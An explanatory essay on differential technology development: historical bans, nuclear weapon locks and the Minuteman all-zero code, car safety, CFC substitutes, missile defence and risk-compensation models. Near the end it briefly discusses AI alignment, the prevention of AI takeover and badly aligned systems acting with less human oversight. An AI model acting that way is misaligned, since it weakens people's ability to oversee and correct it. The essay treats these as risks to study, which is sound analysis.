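# Defensive and safemaking technologies: choosing what to develop first to reduce catastrophic risk

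## Why the order in which technologies arrive matters

Some technologies, such as locks on nuclear weapons, vaccines, and the clean energy that replaces coal, exist mainly to make other technologies less dangerous. Anders Sandberg calls these "safemaking" technologies in *Differential Technology Development* (2024). The strategy of developing them early is called differential technology development. Its supporters want funders and governments to change the relative timing of inventions so that protection arrives before a danger or soon after it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy in *Existential Risks* (2002), and later writers have applied it mostly to biotechnology and artificial intelligence.

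The practice is much older than the name. Sandberg traces it to the Mohists, followers of the thinker Mo Di, or Mozi, in the China of the Warring States (479–221 BCE). They condemned unprovoked aggression but were not pacifists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism*, some of them specialised in defensive warfare and rushed to help cities under threat. In one story, translated in the Chinese Text Project's *Gong Shu*, Mozi lays out his belt as a model city and uses a small stick for his weapons. The engineer Gong Shu Ban tries nine siege machines against the model and fails each time. He then hints that he could have Mozi murdered, but Mozi answers that three hundred disciples are already waiting with his equipment on the wall of Song, the threatened state. (The siege manuals that survive in the book called the *Mozi* are probably the work of later followers, as Tanaka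 notes in *The Construction of City Walls*.) The Mohists could not stop people from building siege engines, but they could put defences in place before the engines arrived.

### Basic terms

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a disaster on the scale of a whole civilisation. Writers set different thresholds. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) sets it at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom reserves the term "existential risk" for worse outcomes, those that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so a world war from which humanity recovers does not qualify.

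A dual-use technology can be used to protect or to harm. DNA synthesis is an example, since the same service can supply a vaccine developer and someone assembling a pathogen. The hazard rate is the chance per year of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The unprotected period is the time between the arrival of a danger and the deployment of working protection against it.

### The technology completion conjecture

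The case for influencing when technologies arrive starts from pessimism about prohibiting them. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture requires people to gain the ability to fly, for example, but not to build every possible aircraft. Bostrom argues that neglect doesn't keep a capability out of reach for ever, because researchers may reach it indirectly, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Sandberg's examples are Leonardo da Vinci, who imagined flight by airscrew a few centuries before the helicopter, and Charles Babbage, whose programmable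 calculator of the 1820s went mostly unbuilt until 1991.

Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if some capability is physically possible but too hard to develop with any amount of effort, or if it is within reach but nobody ever develops it. Sandberg grants that a strict reading fails because there are far more possible machines than a finite universe has resources to build, but he finds this objection uninteresting. He cares about whether an advanced civilisation could get any significant capability that somebody in it wants, even if only one person or a small group wants it.

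Permanent bans look unreliable because they have to hold against every laboratory, company and state for as long as research goes on. Sandberg connects this with the unilateralist's curse, which he had described earlier with Bostrom and Thomas Douglas. They argued that if any one of many independent actors can take a step with global consequences, somebody will probably take it by mistake, even when all of them mean well. If, for illustration, each of fifty research groups has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmful project to be worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The same arithmetic favours useful protective projects, which may need only one willing funder.

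The conjecture does not specify when technologies will arrive, though. Bostrom accepts that research funding can bring some capabilities forward relative to others, and points out that people who have a capability need not use it. A second made-up example shows how much timing could matter. Suppose a new weapon creates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until a working defence is in place. Both technologies eventually exist either way, but the chance of a catastrophe before the defence arrives is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰) if it takes thirty years and just under 10 per cent if it takes ten.

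### How past bans have fared

The conjecture is about the very long run, but a policymaker might reasonably settle for a ban that lasts a century. Sandberg therefore reviewed nearly twenty historical attempts to suppress or control a technology, from margarine to nuclear weapons.

Bans tended to hold where the technology needed large, expensive, visible infrastructure. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. The general secret got out, but governments could still restrict raw materials, processes and key components, and Sandberg thinks political pressure has done more than law to keep the system going. Weak demand also helped. Most countries condemned and banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and hardly anyone has wanted it since. Bans also worked better when one body made and enforced the decision, as with the American system of patent secrecy orders, which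 Congress formalised in 1952. These orders let the government keep an invention out of the public domain, and follow-on invention stays lower even after officials lift them.

Where those conditions were missing, bans mostly failed. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of advanced encryption through export controls, but code is easy to move and the internet was growing. Recreational drugs are still widely produced and used after decades of global enforcement because the incentives are strong. Embryonic stem cell research has continued despite American restrictions because many independent parties could support it. In 1996 Congress cut off federal money for research that destroys human embryos, but private funders carried on, and US states put up their own money to keep the work from moving abroad.

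Drug bans restrict researchers most, because researchers mostly work in the open, inside organisations that try to follow the law. Scientific study of the use of banned drugs fell drastically, while traffickers kept devising new substances and better smuggling methods. A broad ban on a dangerous field could similarly drive out the people who would have built defences.

Sandberg's survey of bans is limited evidence, because he chose the cases himself and some of the successes prove little. The 1977 convention against military weather modification, for example, prohibited something that had never worked well and still doesn't. The survey may also miss some successes, since a ban that stopped a technology early would leave historians very little to find. His conclusion that none of the bans was watertight still seems safe. The conditions for success are not reassuring, because they fit nuclear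 weapons well but not a cheap weapon made in a small biology laboratory. Even the nuclear case owes a great deal to physics. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, and he expects that secrecy there would fail, probably soon.

### Three wordings of the principle

In his original 2002 argument, Bostrom wrote that an imperfectly enforced ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but that with self-replicating nanobots, microscopic machines that could copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be the end of humanity. Since no ban on a commercially attractive technology was likely to be perfect, he focused on influencing how fast technologies are developed and perhaps in what order. He defined differential technological development as trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies"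 while speeding up the implementation of beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom's 2019 restatement of the principle replaces "implementation" with "development". It singles out technologies that raise existential risk as ones to slow down, and technologies that reduce existential risks "posed by nature or by other technologies" as ones to speed up. He was also willing to apply the principle to lesser catastrophes. He explained why it is compatible with technological determinism. Even if every possible technology will eventually be developed, the protective ones should come first or, failing that, the gap should be short enough for other countermeasures, or luck, to cover it. He acknowledged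 that changing the order does not solve the problem by itself where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where destruction keeps the advantage even once both technologies are mature.

Sandberg's version is shorter: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." Bostrom's wordings sort individual inventions into dangerous and beneficial, while Sandberg's focuses on how one invention changes the risk from another, whether by modifying that other invention, guarding against it or replacing it. This makes it natural to consider a whole portfolio of technologies. Sandberg is also more interested in speeding technologies up than in slowing them down. Defensive acceleration, Vitalik Buterin's programme for advancing technologies that favour defence, has the same emphasis.

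Sandberg's wording comes from a joint paper that Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) posted as *Differential technology development*. In the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) renamed the approach "risk-sensitive innovation".

### What a different order could change

Some technologies can't be developed until others exist. Telescopes required clear glass, and Emanuel Swedenborg observed in 1714 that heavier-than-air flight would need a motor with enough force for its weight. But many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, and Sandberg argues that their order is largely accidental. Some are known to be possible long before anybody invests in them.

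His main historical example is vaccination. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and says that developing them first would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. The example is plausible, since Chinese records document inoculation against smallpox in 1549, and the practice may go back several centuries further. Bostrom suggests that for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, the European inventions that enabled ocean travel amounted to a civilisation-destroying technology.

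However, the right order would have made a much better outcome possible but would not have guaranteed it, because someone would still have had to deliver the protection. Inoculation in China did nothing for people in Mexico. Protection against several diseases would have had to reach the populations at risk, and many of the people best placed to bring it were there to conquer. Michael Nielsen (2024) points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that a group which withholds a vaccine from its enemies has turned it into something close to a weapon.

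The right order can also be hard to determine. In 2002 Bostrom argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that having it early would shorten the period between the arrival of dangerous nanobots and adequate defences. Developing nanotechnology first, in his view, would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen replies that this is far from obvious, because superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technology development.

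### Nielsen's defence of partial bans

Nielsen also thinks that Bostrom's 2002 argument gives up on bans too quickly. He writes that the locks on his house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. In his larger example, nuclear power, public opposition didn't stop the technology overall, but it plausibly stopped or considerably delayed certain kinds that had large commercial potential. It did this without an outright ban, by making them too expensive to develop. Nielsen argues that commercial potential was never a fixed property of the technology and that public sentiment can change it radically. This is his answer to the possible objection that a technology nobody can afford to develop has no large commercial potential.

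Nielsen gives the Dutch company ASML as an example of a bottleneck. ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the US government has used that position since 2018 to restrict what China can buy. Nielsen expects others to replicate the machines eventually, perhaps in well over a decade.

The lock analogy works less well for the dangers that worried Bostrom most. Each burglary does limited harm, so a lock that stops most of them prevents most of the harm, but a single release of a self-replicating weapon might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Still, the two writers are closer than Nielsen's criticism suggests. Slowing dangerous technologies was half of Bostrom's definition from the start, and in 2019 he accepted "limited curtailments" of research. His example was the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bomb material obtainable with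 less energy and a smaller plant, and which he expected to lower the price of nuclear energy only slightly.

The remaining difference between them is mostly about what a ban is for. A ban that collapses after fifteen years has failed as a permanent solution, but it can still change the order in which technologies arrive if people use those years to build the defence.

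## Three ways one technology can make another safer

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues define three kinds of technology that reduce the risk from "risk-increasing" technologies, which either cause lasting harm, as coal power does, or could cause a catastrophe. A safety technology modifies the risk-increasing technology itself. A defensive technology lowers the risk without modifying that technology. A substitute technology provides similar benefits with less risk.

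For a funder, the main practical difference is who has to cooperate. A lock on a bomb works only if the bomb's owner installs and uses it. A vaccine can work against an engineered virus without help from the virus's makers, though other people have to take it. A safer refrigerant helps only if companies use it in their refrigerators and households buy them.

### Safety technology: locks on nuclear weapons

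A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. It makes misuse less likely without reducing the weapon's explosive power. Other safety technologies reduce the harm from ordinary use. Sandberg's example is carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from a fossil-fuel power station.

By 1962 the United States had spread nuclear weapons across Europe, some of them on allied aircraft and missiles. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the options for locking them in a memo attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four possible aims, in rising order of technical difficulty:

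- stopping a single psychotic individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it

Wiesner thought existing safeguards gave some protection against a lone individual. Defeating a thief would take more research, because the weapon would have to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

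Kennedy chose the widest of five programmes, which covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands. Wiesner's memo put the cost at about $23 million and completion at August 1964. Most aircraft bombs and longer-range warheads were to get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Technicians would fit a combination lock over the arming plug's socket on bombs that couldn't easily take one, until something better was available. The programme had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon too small for the available locks.

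Those stopgaps lasted a long time. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

A lock's protection also depends on the people who hold the code. Wiesner reassured Kennedy that commanders could always release the code to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the readiness and level of control that existed before the locks. This probably made the programme easier for the armed forces to accept, but it also meant that the owner could cancel the protection without changing the hardware.

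### The dispute over the all-zero codes

The NATO programme did not cover the Minuteman, the long-range missile that the United States kept in silos at home. In August 1963 officials put off a decision on locks for it until they had a feasibility report (US Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, later believed that the locks had been installed. He told Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, that he had personally seen to their installation and thought them essential (Blair, 2004).

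In Blair's own account, the launch centres had a panel for unlocking the missiles, but its code was 00000000 until 1977. He says the crews all knew this, and that their checklist included making sure the panel was still set to zeros. The Air Force denied this in a document for Congress, stating that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman.

Blair (2015) answered with evidence from the Air Force's technical manuals. The manual in force in June 1973 gives eight zeros as the setting "under normal conditions". That phrase might allow for a different wartime code, but the launch checklist has no step for entering one, and a crew member just turned a switch. The March 1978 checklist includes a step for entering an unlock code, but Blair found no mention of such codes in earlier editions going back to 1962. Blair has much better evidence about how the panel worked.

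The missiles got a real lock in 1977 because it helped Strategic Air Command, which ran them, cut costs. The command wanted to employ fewer crews and proposed to make up for the heavier workload by letting one of the two people on duty sleep. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other around nuclear weapons. According to the command's declassified history, which Blair quotes, the command therefore removed the code from the launch centres and arranged for crews to receive it with the launch order.

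Steven Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher, objects in *The secret code is 00000000* that the story is not really about permissive action links. He distinguishes a permissive action link, which sits inside the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier, from a "use control system", which governs the missile carrying the weapon. The links were meant for weapons in allied hands, or so close to the front that Soviet-bloc forces might capture them, and not for restraining American launch officers. He adds that the Pentagon worried a great deal about a fault that might stop it from using its weapons in a war, so the zeros didn't surprise him much.

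Given Bellovin's distinction, the zeros are not evidence against the locks in Europe. But the Minuteman panel was a safety technology in the wider sense, and it shows how one can fail even after it is installed. The owner of a dangerous technology usually wants it to work on demand, and so has a reason to delay or weaken a safety feature that might get in the way, or to leave it switched off.

Persuading many owners to make a technology safer is harder than persuading one. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post about the work of Sandbrink and colleagues, quotes their warning that safemaking may be difficult unless one actor, or a handful of coordinating actors, leads the technology's development. Commercial owners can be more willing, since accidents drive away customers and bring lawsuits. An analysis on VoxEU found that after a series of radiation accidents, medical device makers across the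 industry, including firms that had not been involved, developed safer technology.

A safety feature can also be dangerous in itself. The Cato Institute's *Redistributing Risk* gives the example of Tris, a flame retardant. In the early 1970s American regulators hurriedly required manufacturers to treat children's pyjamas with it, and scientists later found that it could cause cancer.

### Why late safety features work badly

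Sandberg draws a general lesson from the nuclear locks, citing a maxim from security engineering: "Security should be built in, not bolt-on." He thinks early design choices constrain a project so much that safety technologies added late are often ineffective. He calls this a small-scale version of differential technology development, and thinks the lesson applies even more strongly to how an organisation handles security.

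The locks show both problems. A bomb designed without a lock had no good place for one, so it got a combination lock over a socket. By the time locks were available, the armed forces had also built their training and war plans around quick use, and Sandberg blames military resentment for much of the delay. Wiesner saw the engineering problem in 1962 and urged Kennedy to have an improved lock built into the electronics of all future weapons, "so that the option of a permissive link would always exist". Designers later put locks deep inside the weapon, so that entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock would disable the weapon.

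But designers often don't know early on what to guard against. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats this as a dilemma between knowledge and control, because people can change a technology most easily while they know least about its effects. *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* describes one response, a movement to make safety an active concern from the start of research through to the finished product. Wiesner's proposal was a modest version of the same idea. Leaving room for a lock takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to predict exactly how the lock will be used.

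Arriving late matters less for technologies that don't depend on the original design. A new vaccine can work without any change to the virus, and a new refrigerant can go into next year's refrigerators. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that their approach can still be useful when some harmful technologies have already spread widely.

### Defensive technology: surviving a car crash

Sandberg's examples of defensive technology are the seat belts, crumple zones, safety glass and airbags in a modern car. They reduce injuries when a crash happens, but they don't change the engine or how the car is driven, and they mostly don't prevent crashes.

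A crash injures people by stopping them too abruptly. The average deceleration is v²/2d, where v is the speed before impact and d is the distance over which the body stops. Someone who hits a rigid dashboard at 50 km/h and stops within 10 centimetres decelerates at an average of about 98 times the acceleration of gravity. If a crumpling car and a stretching belt extend the distance to 60 centimetres, the figure falls to about 16. The belt also ties the passenger to the car, so the two slow down together, and the airbag spreads the remaining force over the head and chest.

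The car is an awkward illustration of the definition, though. Sandberg calls these features defensive because they add to the car without changing its basic technology, but the same is true of a lock on a bomb. And a manufacturer has to build in an airbag, just as a weapon's owner has to fit a lock. If the point of the category is that protection doesn't need the cooperation of whoever controls the danger, Sandberg gives a better example elsewhere. Mature quantum computers should be able to break nearly all the encryption now in use, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to introduce encryption that can withstand them, which they can do without permission from the builders of quantum computers.

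The people at risk have to adopt the defence instead. Everyone with a secret has to change their encryption, and every passenger has to fasten a seat belt. Low (2019) reports a 2014 survey in which only 38 per cent of New York taxi passengers over 16 said they wore a belt, which the law did not require them to do. Some people who always buckle up in their own cars don't do so in taxis. Low cites two psychologists who suggested that passengers see taxi trips as short, trust professional drivers and wrongly think the back seat is safer. A defence that works perfectly in a laboratory can therefore prevent much less harm than its designers expect.

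Protection can also change behaviour or move the danger to somebody else. The theory of risk compensation holds that people who feel safer take more risks. According to Slate's *The insidious idea about "safety" that keeps putting us in danger*, empirical tests of the theory have usually given ambiguous results or strongly contradicted it. It is easier to see how protection shifts risk to others. *Thinking Out Loud* mentions large sport utility vehicles, which protect their occupants at the expense of people in smaller cars.

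Cars spread slowly and unevenly, and Sandberg thinks this gave people time to observe the harm and develop protection. Crashes are also common and mostly separate from one another, so engineers can learn from thousands of them to improve the next model. Defenders against a pandemic weapon or a nuclear war can't count on having many small failures to learn from. Car safety is therefore good evidence that defensive technology can work, but weaker evidence that people can wait for a danger to appear before they start developing defenses.

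### Substitute technology: replacing the chemicals that destroy ozone

For decades manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and aerosol cans. These gases are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life on the ground from the same light.

The other kinds of safemaking technology could have helped only a little. Better seals would have reduced leaks from refrigerators, but an aerosol can releases its gas by design. Sunscreen protects people, but not crops or plankton. Replacing CFCs removed the source of the problem, and it was feasible because users wanted cold food and working spray cans rather than the chemicals themselves.

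Even so, people don't always choose a safer product on their own. A household that bought a CFC-free refrigerator got almost none of the benefit to the ozone layer, so it had little reason to pay more. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to cut production of CFCs, which gave chemical companies a market for replacements. The replacements made the restrictions easier to comply with. Bostrom had cited ozone-destroying chemicals as a case where an imperfect ban might be enough, and the availability of substitutes is a large part of the reason.

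The story also shows the most common way substitutes fail, which is by bringing risks of their own. Hydrofluorocarbons, a major group of replacements, contain no chlorine and so spare the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to phase them down as well. *The low-carbon risk society* finds similar trade-offs in technologies that replace fossil fuels or reduce the need for them. It describes twelve each for solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-efficiency retrofits, and sorts them by whether the new risk differs in kind from the old one and whether it falls on different people. These counts don't measure the size of the risks, and it may be worth accepting twelve small problems to remove one enormous one.

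A more basic limit is that a substitute only attracts users who are willing to do without the dangerous feature. Sandberg discusses self-spreading vaccines, which use a modified virus to pass between wild animals. They could be a cheap way to control disease at its source, but they pose obvious biosecurity risks, and delivering the vaccine without a virus could achieve the same end more safely. This alternative would draw away scientists who want to protect animals, but not anyone who aims to build a virus that spreads.

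### Technologies that fit more than one class

Sandberg counts tools for verifying compliance with agreements as safety technologies, because they can reduce misuse of a dual-use technology. This classification fits a tamper-proof camera inside a uranium plant, which needs the plant owner's consent. It fits a satellite that counts missile silos less well, because the satellite doesn't modify the missiles or need their owner's consent. The satellite looks more like a defensive technology, and the difference would matter a great deal to a treaty negotiator.

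DNA synthesis screening is harder to classify. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a pathogen. Screening is a safety technology if the risk-increasing technology is the synthesis service, because it modifies that service, and a defensive technology if it is the engineered pathogen, because it makes the pathogen harder to produce without changing it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) takes something like the defensive view, and lists the monitoring of DNA synthesis under defensive acceleration. The safety label is more informative about adoption, because screening needs the cooperation of the synthesis companies, and a customer with bad intentions can look for one that doesn't screen. Sandberg points out that benchtop DNA synthesis machines will need new forms of protection too.

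AI alignment research tries to design AI systems whose own goals are compatible with human welfare. It is a safety technology for AI and close to a pure case of building safety in. Sandberg contrasts it with confining a system's behaviour, as factories do when they keep industrial robots away from people. Confinement rules out many of the most valuable uses, such as self-driving vehicles and answering open-ended questions. If a safe superintelligence also sped up defences against nanotechnology, as Bostrom hoped in 2002, alignment research would be a defensive technology for that field. The same research can therefore belong to different classes for different dangers. Sandbrink and colleagues see merit in a broad definition of technology that includes methods and the design of institutions, and this would cover alignment, which some people may hesitate to call a technology.

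Some inventions belong to two classes for the same danger. A landmine that deactivates itself after a few months is a safety technology if the designer thinks of it as a modified mine, and a substitute if an army buys it in place of the old kind. The label matters little here, because in either case the army has to cooperate and the new mine has to do enough of what the army wanted from the old one.

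### Securing, assuring and insuring

The blog post *Beyond Defensive Technology* groups these technologies differently. Securing technologies, such as encryption, firebreaks and systems for verifying agreements on AI, make sure a system works as intended. Assuring technologies help people find out what is coming, for example through pandemic forecasting or reports of AI incidents. Insuring technologies, such as sprinklers, airbags and financial insurance, limit damage or help people recover.

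The securing, assuring and insuring scheme groups technologies mainly by when and how they protect, whereas Sandbrink and colleagues classify them by how they relate to the danger. The two can be used together. The first makes it easy to notice, for example, that a country relying entirely on locks would have nothing to help it after a lock failed. It is less helpful for identifying who has to adopt a technology. It puts airbags and insurance policies together, although airbags need a car manufacturer and insurance policies need an underwriter. It also leaves out substitutes, such as tasers in place of guns, which the post discusses separately. The post warns that people may use a less harmful weapon more often.

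The post claims more broadly that good defensive technologies preserve the status quo against both attackers and accidents. They can therefore also protect things that ought to change. If a dictator monitors citizens with AI models, research that makes models harder to subvert will make the surveillance harder to escape.

A commenter replied that preserving the status quo and being defensive are separate properties. On this view, a technology is offensive if it encourages a pre-emptive strike and defensive if it enables retaliation. A disruptive invention overturns the existing order, but it may help either the incumbent or the underdog and make attacks more or less worthwhile.

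The commenter seems right that a technology can be protective without preserving the status quo. Smallpox vaccination was plainly protective, but it ended a state of affairs that had lasted for many centuries. The test of first strikes and retaliation has a different problem, because it would count a nuclear missile submarine as defensive even though its missiles could cause a catastrophe. Sandbrink and colleagues avoid both problems by defining protection as a reduction in risk from a specified technology. Their definition doesn't specify whose interests the protection serves, so the post's warning about dictators still applies.

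### What makes a safemaking technology likely to work

Sandberg lists favourable conditions, drawing partly on work by Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson on when technology can solve social problems.

- **People can judge its effects.** This is easiest when the technology acts directly on the problem and people agree on what would count as success. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and unpredictable.
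- **Several funders can assess it independently.** This is the unilateralist's curse working in reverse.
- **Extra effort would speed it up.** Good candidates are simple or neglected, or improve a technical core that already exists. Sandberg thinks it is often a good sign if the work is unglamorous.
- **Research policy can influence it.** Grants cannot produce everything, and competition or a shared vision is rarely enough alone.
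- **It reduces the risk and spreads easily.** Ideally it is simple, becomes cheaper, meets little resistance and is present where people need it.
- **Its developers can make it safe too.** Tris-treated pyjamas would have failed this condition.

Sandberg adds that a safemaking technology may compete with appealing alternatives that leave the risk unchanged. Blair says the Minuteman panel was such an alternative until 1977, because crews could go through the steps of unlocking a missile without a code from anyone outside the launch centre.

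## How to tell whether a technology really protects

The first of Sandberg's favourable conditions is that people can judge a technology's effects. Nielsen doubts that they can do this reliably for new technologies. People often shorten differential technology development to "work on defence rather than offence", but Nielsen finds that well-informed people confidently disagree about which technologies are defensive. Some tell him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive. He accepts that flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft are easy cases, but he worries that funders are using the idea to choose among technologies whose main effects lie far in the future.

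### Nielsen's ambiguous cases

A second-strike force is a nuclear force that can survive an attack and retaliate, such as missiles on submarines. It could devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter anyone from using nuclear weapons first. Nielsen thinks its effect may depend on the owner's institutions, military doctrine, relations with other countries and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first. The same submarine could therefore make war more or less likely depending on which country owns it.

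Brain-computer interfaces might strengthen human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with superintelligent AI. They might also let a company, a government or a hacker influence the people who wear them. Their effect depends largely on how they are designed and who owns them, including whether open-source versions exist and whether one failure could affect every user. Nielsen adds in *Which Future?* (2026) that enhancing people could speed up the race towards powerful technologies, and says he can't tell whether it would make the underlying problem better or worse.

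Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, looks protective to people who want to limit global warming. Others think it too dangerous, and Nielsen cites the climate scientist Alan Robock's concern that particles in the stratosphere could disrupt the Indian monsoon and with it many people's food supply. Bostrom's 2019 warning was about forms of geoengineering that would let random individuals drastically change the climate, so it would not apply to a scheme that needed a large fleet of aircraft. Nielsen nonetheless presents Bostrom as treating geoengineering as plainly offensive.

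Vaccines are the clearest case, and Nielsen thinks they protect on balance. But a state planning a biological attack could vaccinate its own population first. Invaders are supposed to have relied on their existing immunity in a similar way when they deliberately infected native peoples with smallpox.

These examples are a good argument against labelling a technology "defensive" and funding it on that basis, but a weaker argument against assessing it at all. Under Sandbrink and colleagues' definition of protection, a funder can ask whether a vaccine would reduce deaths from a particular virus, given who would own the vaccine and who would receive it. That may be hard to answer, but it doesn't require showing that the vaccine would be defensive in all places and at all times.

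### Missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against long-range missiles, which critics nicknamed "Star Wars". Many analysts argued that it would make nuclear war more likely by undermining mutually assured destruction, in which neither side has anything to gain by attacking because the other could still destroy it after a surprise attack. As Nielsen summarises the argument, a shield would make the United States much less vulnerable to retaliation and therefore more able and more likely to strike first. It might also provoke the Soviet Union into a poorly considered action.

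For example, suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 90 per cent of the victim's. One side builds a shield that can stop 90 warheads.

- If the side without the shield attacks first with everything it has, 910 warheads get through, and the shield has made almost no practical difference.
- If the side with the shield attacks first, its victim has 100 warheads left to retaliate with, and only 10 get through.

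The shield stops the same number of warheads either way, but it matters much more to an owner who starts the war.

The side without the shield would also know that, in a crisis, it could land 910 warheads by firing immediately but only 10 by waiting for an attack. It would have a reason to fire early, or to keep its missiles ready to launch on the first warning, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. The side with the shield could foresee this and so have another reason to strike first, even if neither side wanted a war.

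Reagan acknowledged part of the problem in the speech that launched the idea, saying that defences combined with offensive weapons could look like a policy of aggression. The two governments had already limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, and the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002.

Supporters of missile defence can reply that ten warheads getting through could still destroy ten cities, and that no sane leader would accept such a loss. This is a good answer to the claim that a leader with an imperfect shield would be tempted to strike first. It is less reassuring about how the rival would react, because the rival's planners can't be sure how well the shield works and have reason to prepare for the worst.

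The effect of a missile shield depends on what it covers. A shield around missile silos helps the owner's weapons survive a surprise attack but leaves the owner's cities exposed to retaliation. This makes a first strike less attractive to the rival without making one much more attractive to the owner. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed a site of this kind, and the United States briefly operated one in North Dakota in the 1970s.

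Any judgement about missile defence also has to specify the size of the defence and of the arsenal it faces. A dozen interceptors might stop a missile launched by accident, but they couldn't stop a major power from retaliating with the missiles it had left after an attack. A country with only a dozen missiles, however, would still have the same reason to worry that Moscow had in 1983.

### Protection turned to attack

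A protective technology can backfire in four ways. It can provoke a rival, someone can use it to attack, its users can take more risks because they feel safer, and developing it can make the danger arrive sooner.

AI alignment is a current example of a protective technology that people could also use to do harm. Methods that let a responsible developer control a system's behaviour precisely could give the same control to a criminal or a dictator. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. It proposes looking for methods that would prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone such precise control, and recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of dual-use risks.

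*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a similar concern about censorship but opposes a halt to alignment research. It argues that without safeguards, criminals and terrorists could use AI models much more easily, and badly aligned systems would do more harm as they acted with less human oversight. Both papers make plausible arguments about what people could do with these methods, but neither measures how often people do it.

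### Users who feel safer

Risk compensation is easier to measure, and researchers have argued about it longest in road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American car safety regulations had not reduced road deaths. In his account, the regulations saved people inside cars, but protected drivers took more risks, and additional pedestrian deaths cancelled the gain. But in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used data on seat belt use from across the United States and found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the federal road safety agency had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

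Anti-lock brakes gave a result closer to Peltzman's. In a trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s, cabs with the new brakes crashed about as often as cabs without them. Drivers with the new brakes took corners more sharply, according to observers who didn't know which cabs had them. One plausible explanation for the difference from seat belts is that a driver can feel better brakes at every corner and use them to go faster, while a seat belt does nothing noticeable until a crash.

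The measured effect therefore ranges from undetectable to large enough to cancel the benefit. Extra risk-taking cancels small improvements much more easily than large ones. If a device reduces the harm from each risky act by a fraction *s*, users cancel the benefit by taking 1/(1 − *s*) times as many risks. They would have to take twice as many risks to cancel the benefit of a device that halves the harm, but only about 11 per cent more if the device reduces it by 10 per cent.

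### When a safer weapon makes states less cautious

Governments may respond to safety improvements more abruptly than drivers do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology that could cause a disaster for both.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a less capable version it understands better. The most capable version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, lies between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

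In one worked example, the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1 and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. The states' behaviour depends on the chance that a single deployment of the most capable version causes a disaster:

- Below about 17 per cent, both states deploy that version immediately.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard holds back.
- Above about 20 per cent, both wait. If the laggard catches up before anyone masters the technology, both deploy the safer version.

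The example sets the chance of learning at 25 per cent per period and the risk from the safer version at 5 per cent. When the most capable version carries a risk of 21 per cent, the total chance that the race ends in disaster works out at about 4 per cent, because nobody deploys that version before mastering it. If safety researchers reduce that version's risk to 16 per cent, the total rises to about 17 per cent. Even reducing it to 5 per cent, the lowest value the example allows, leaves the total slightly higher than it was at 21 per cent.

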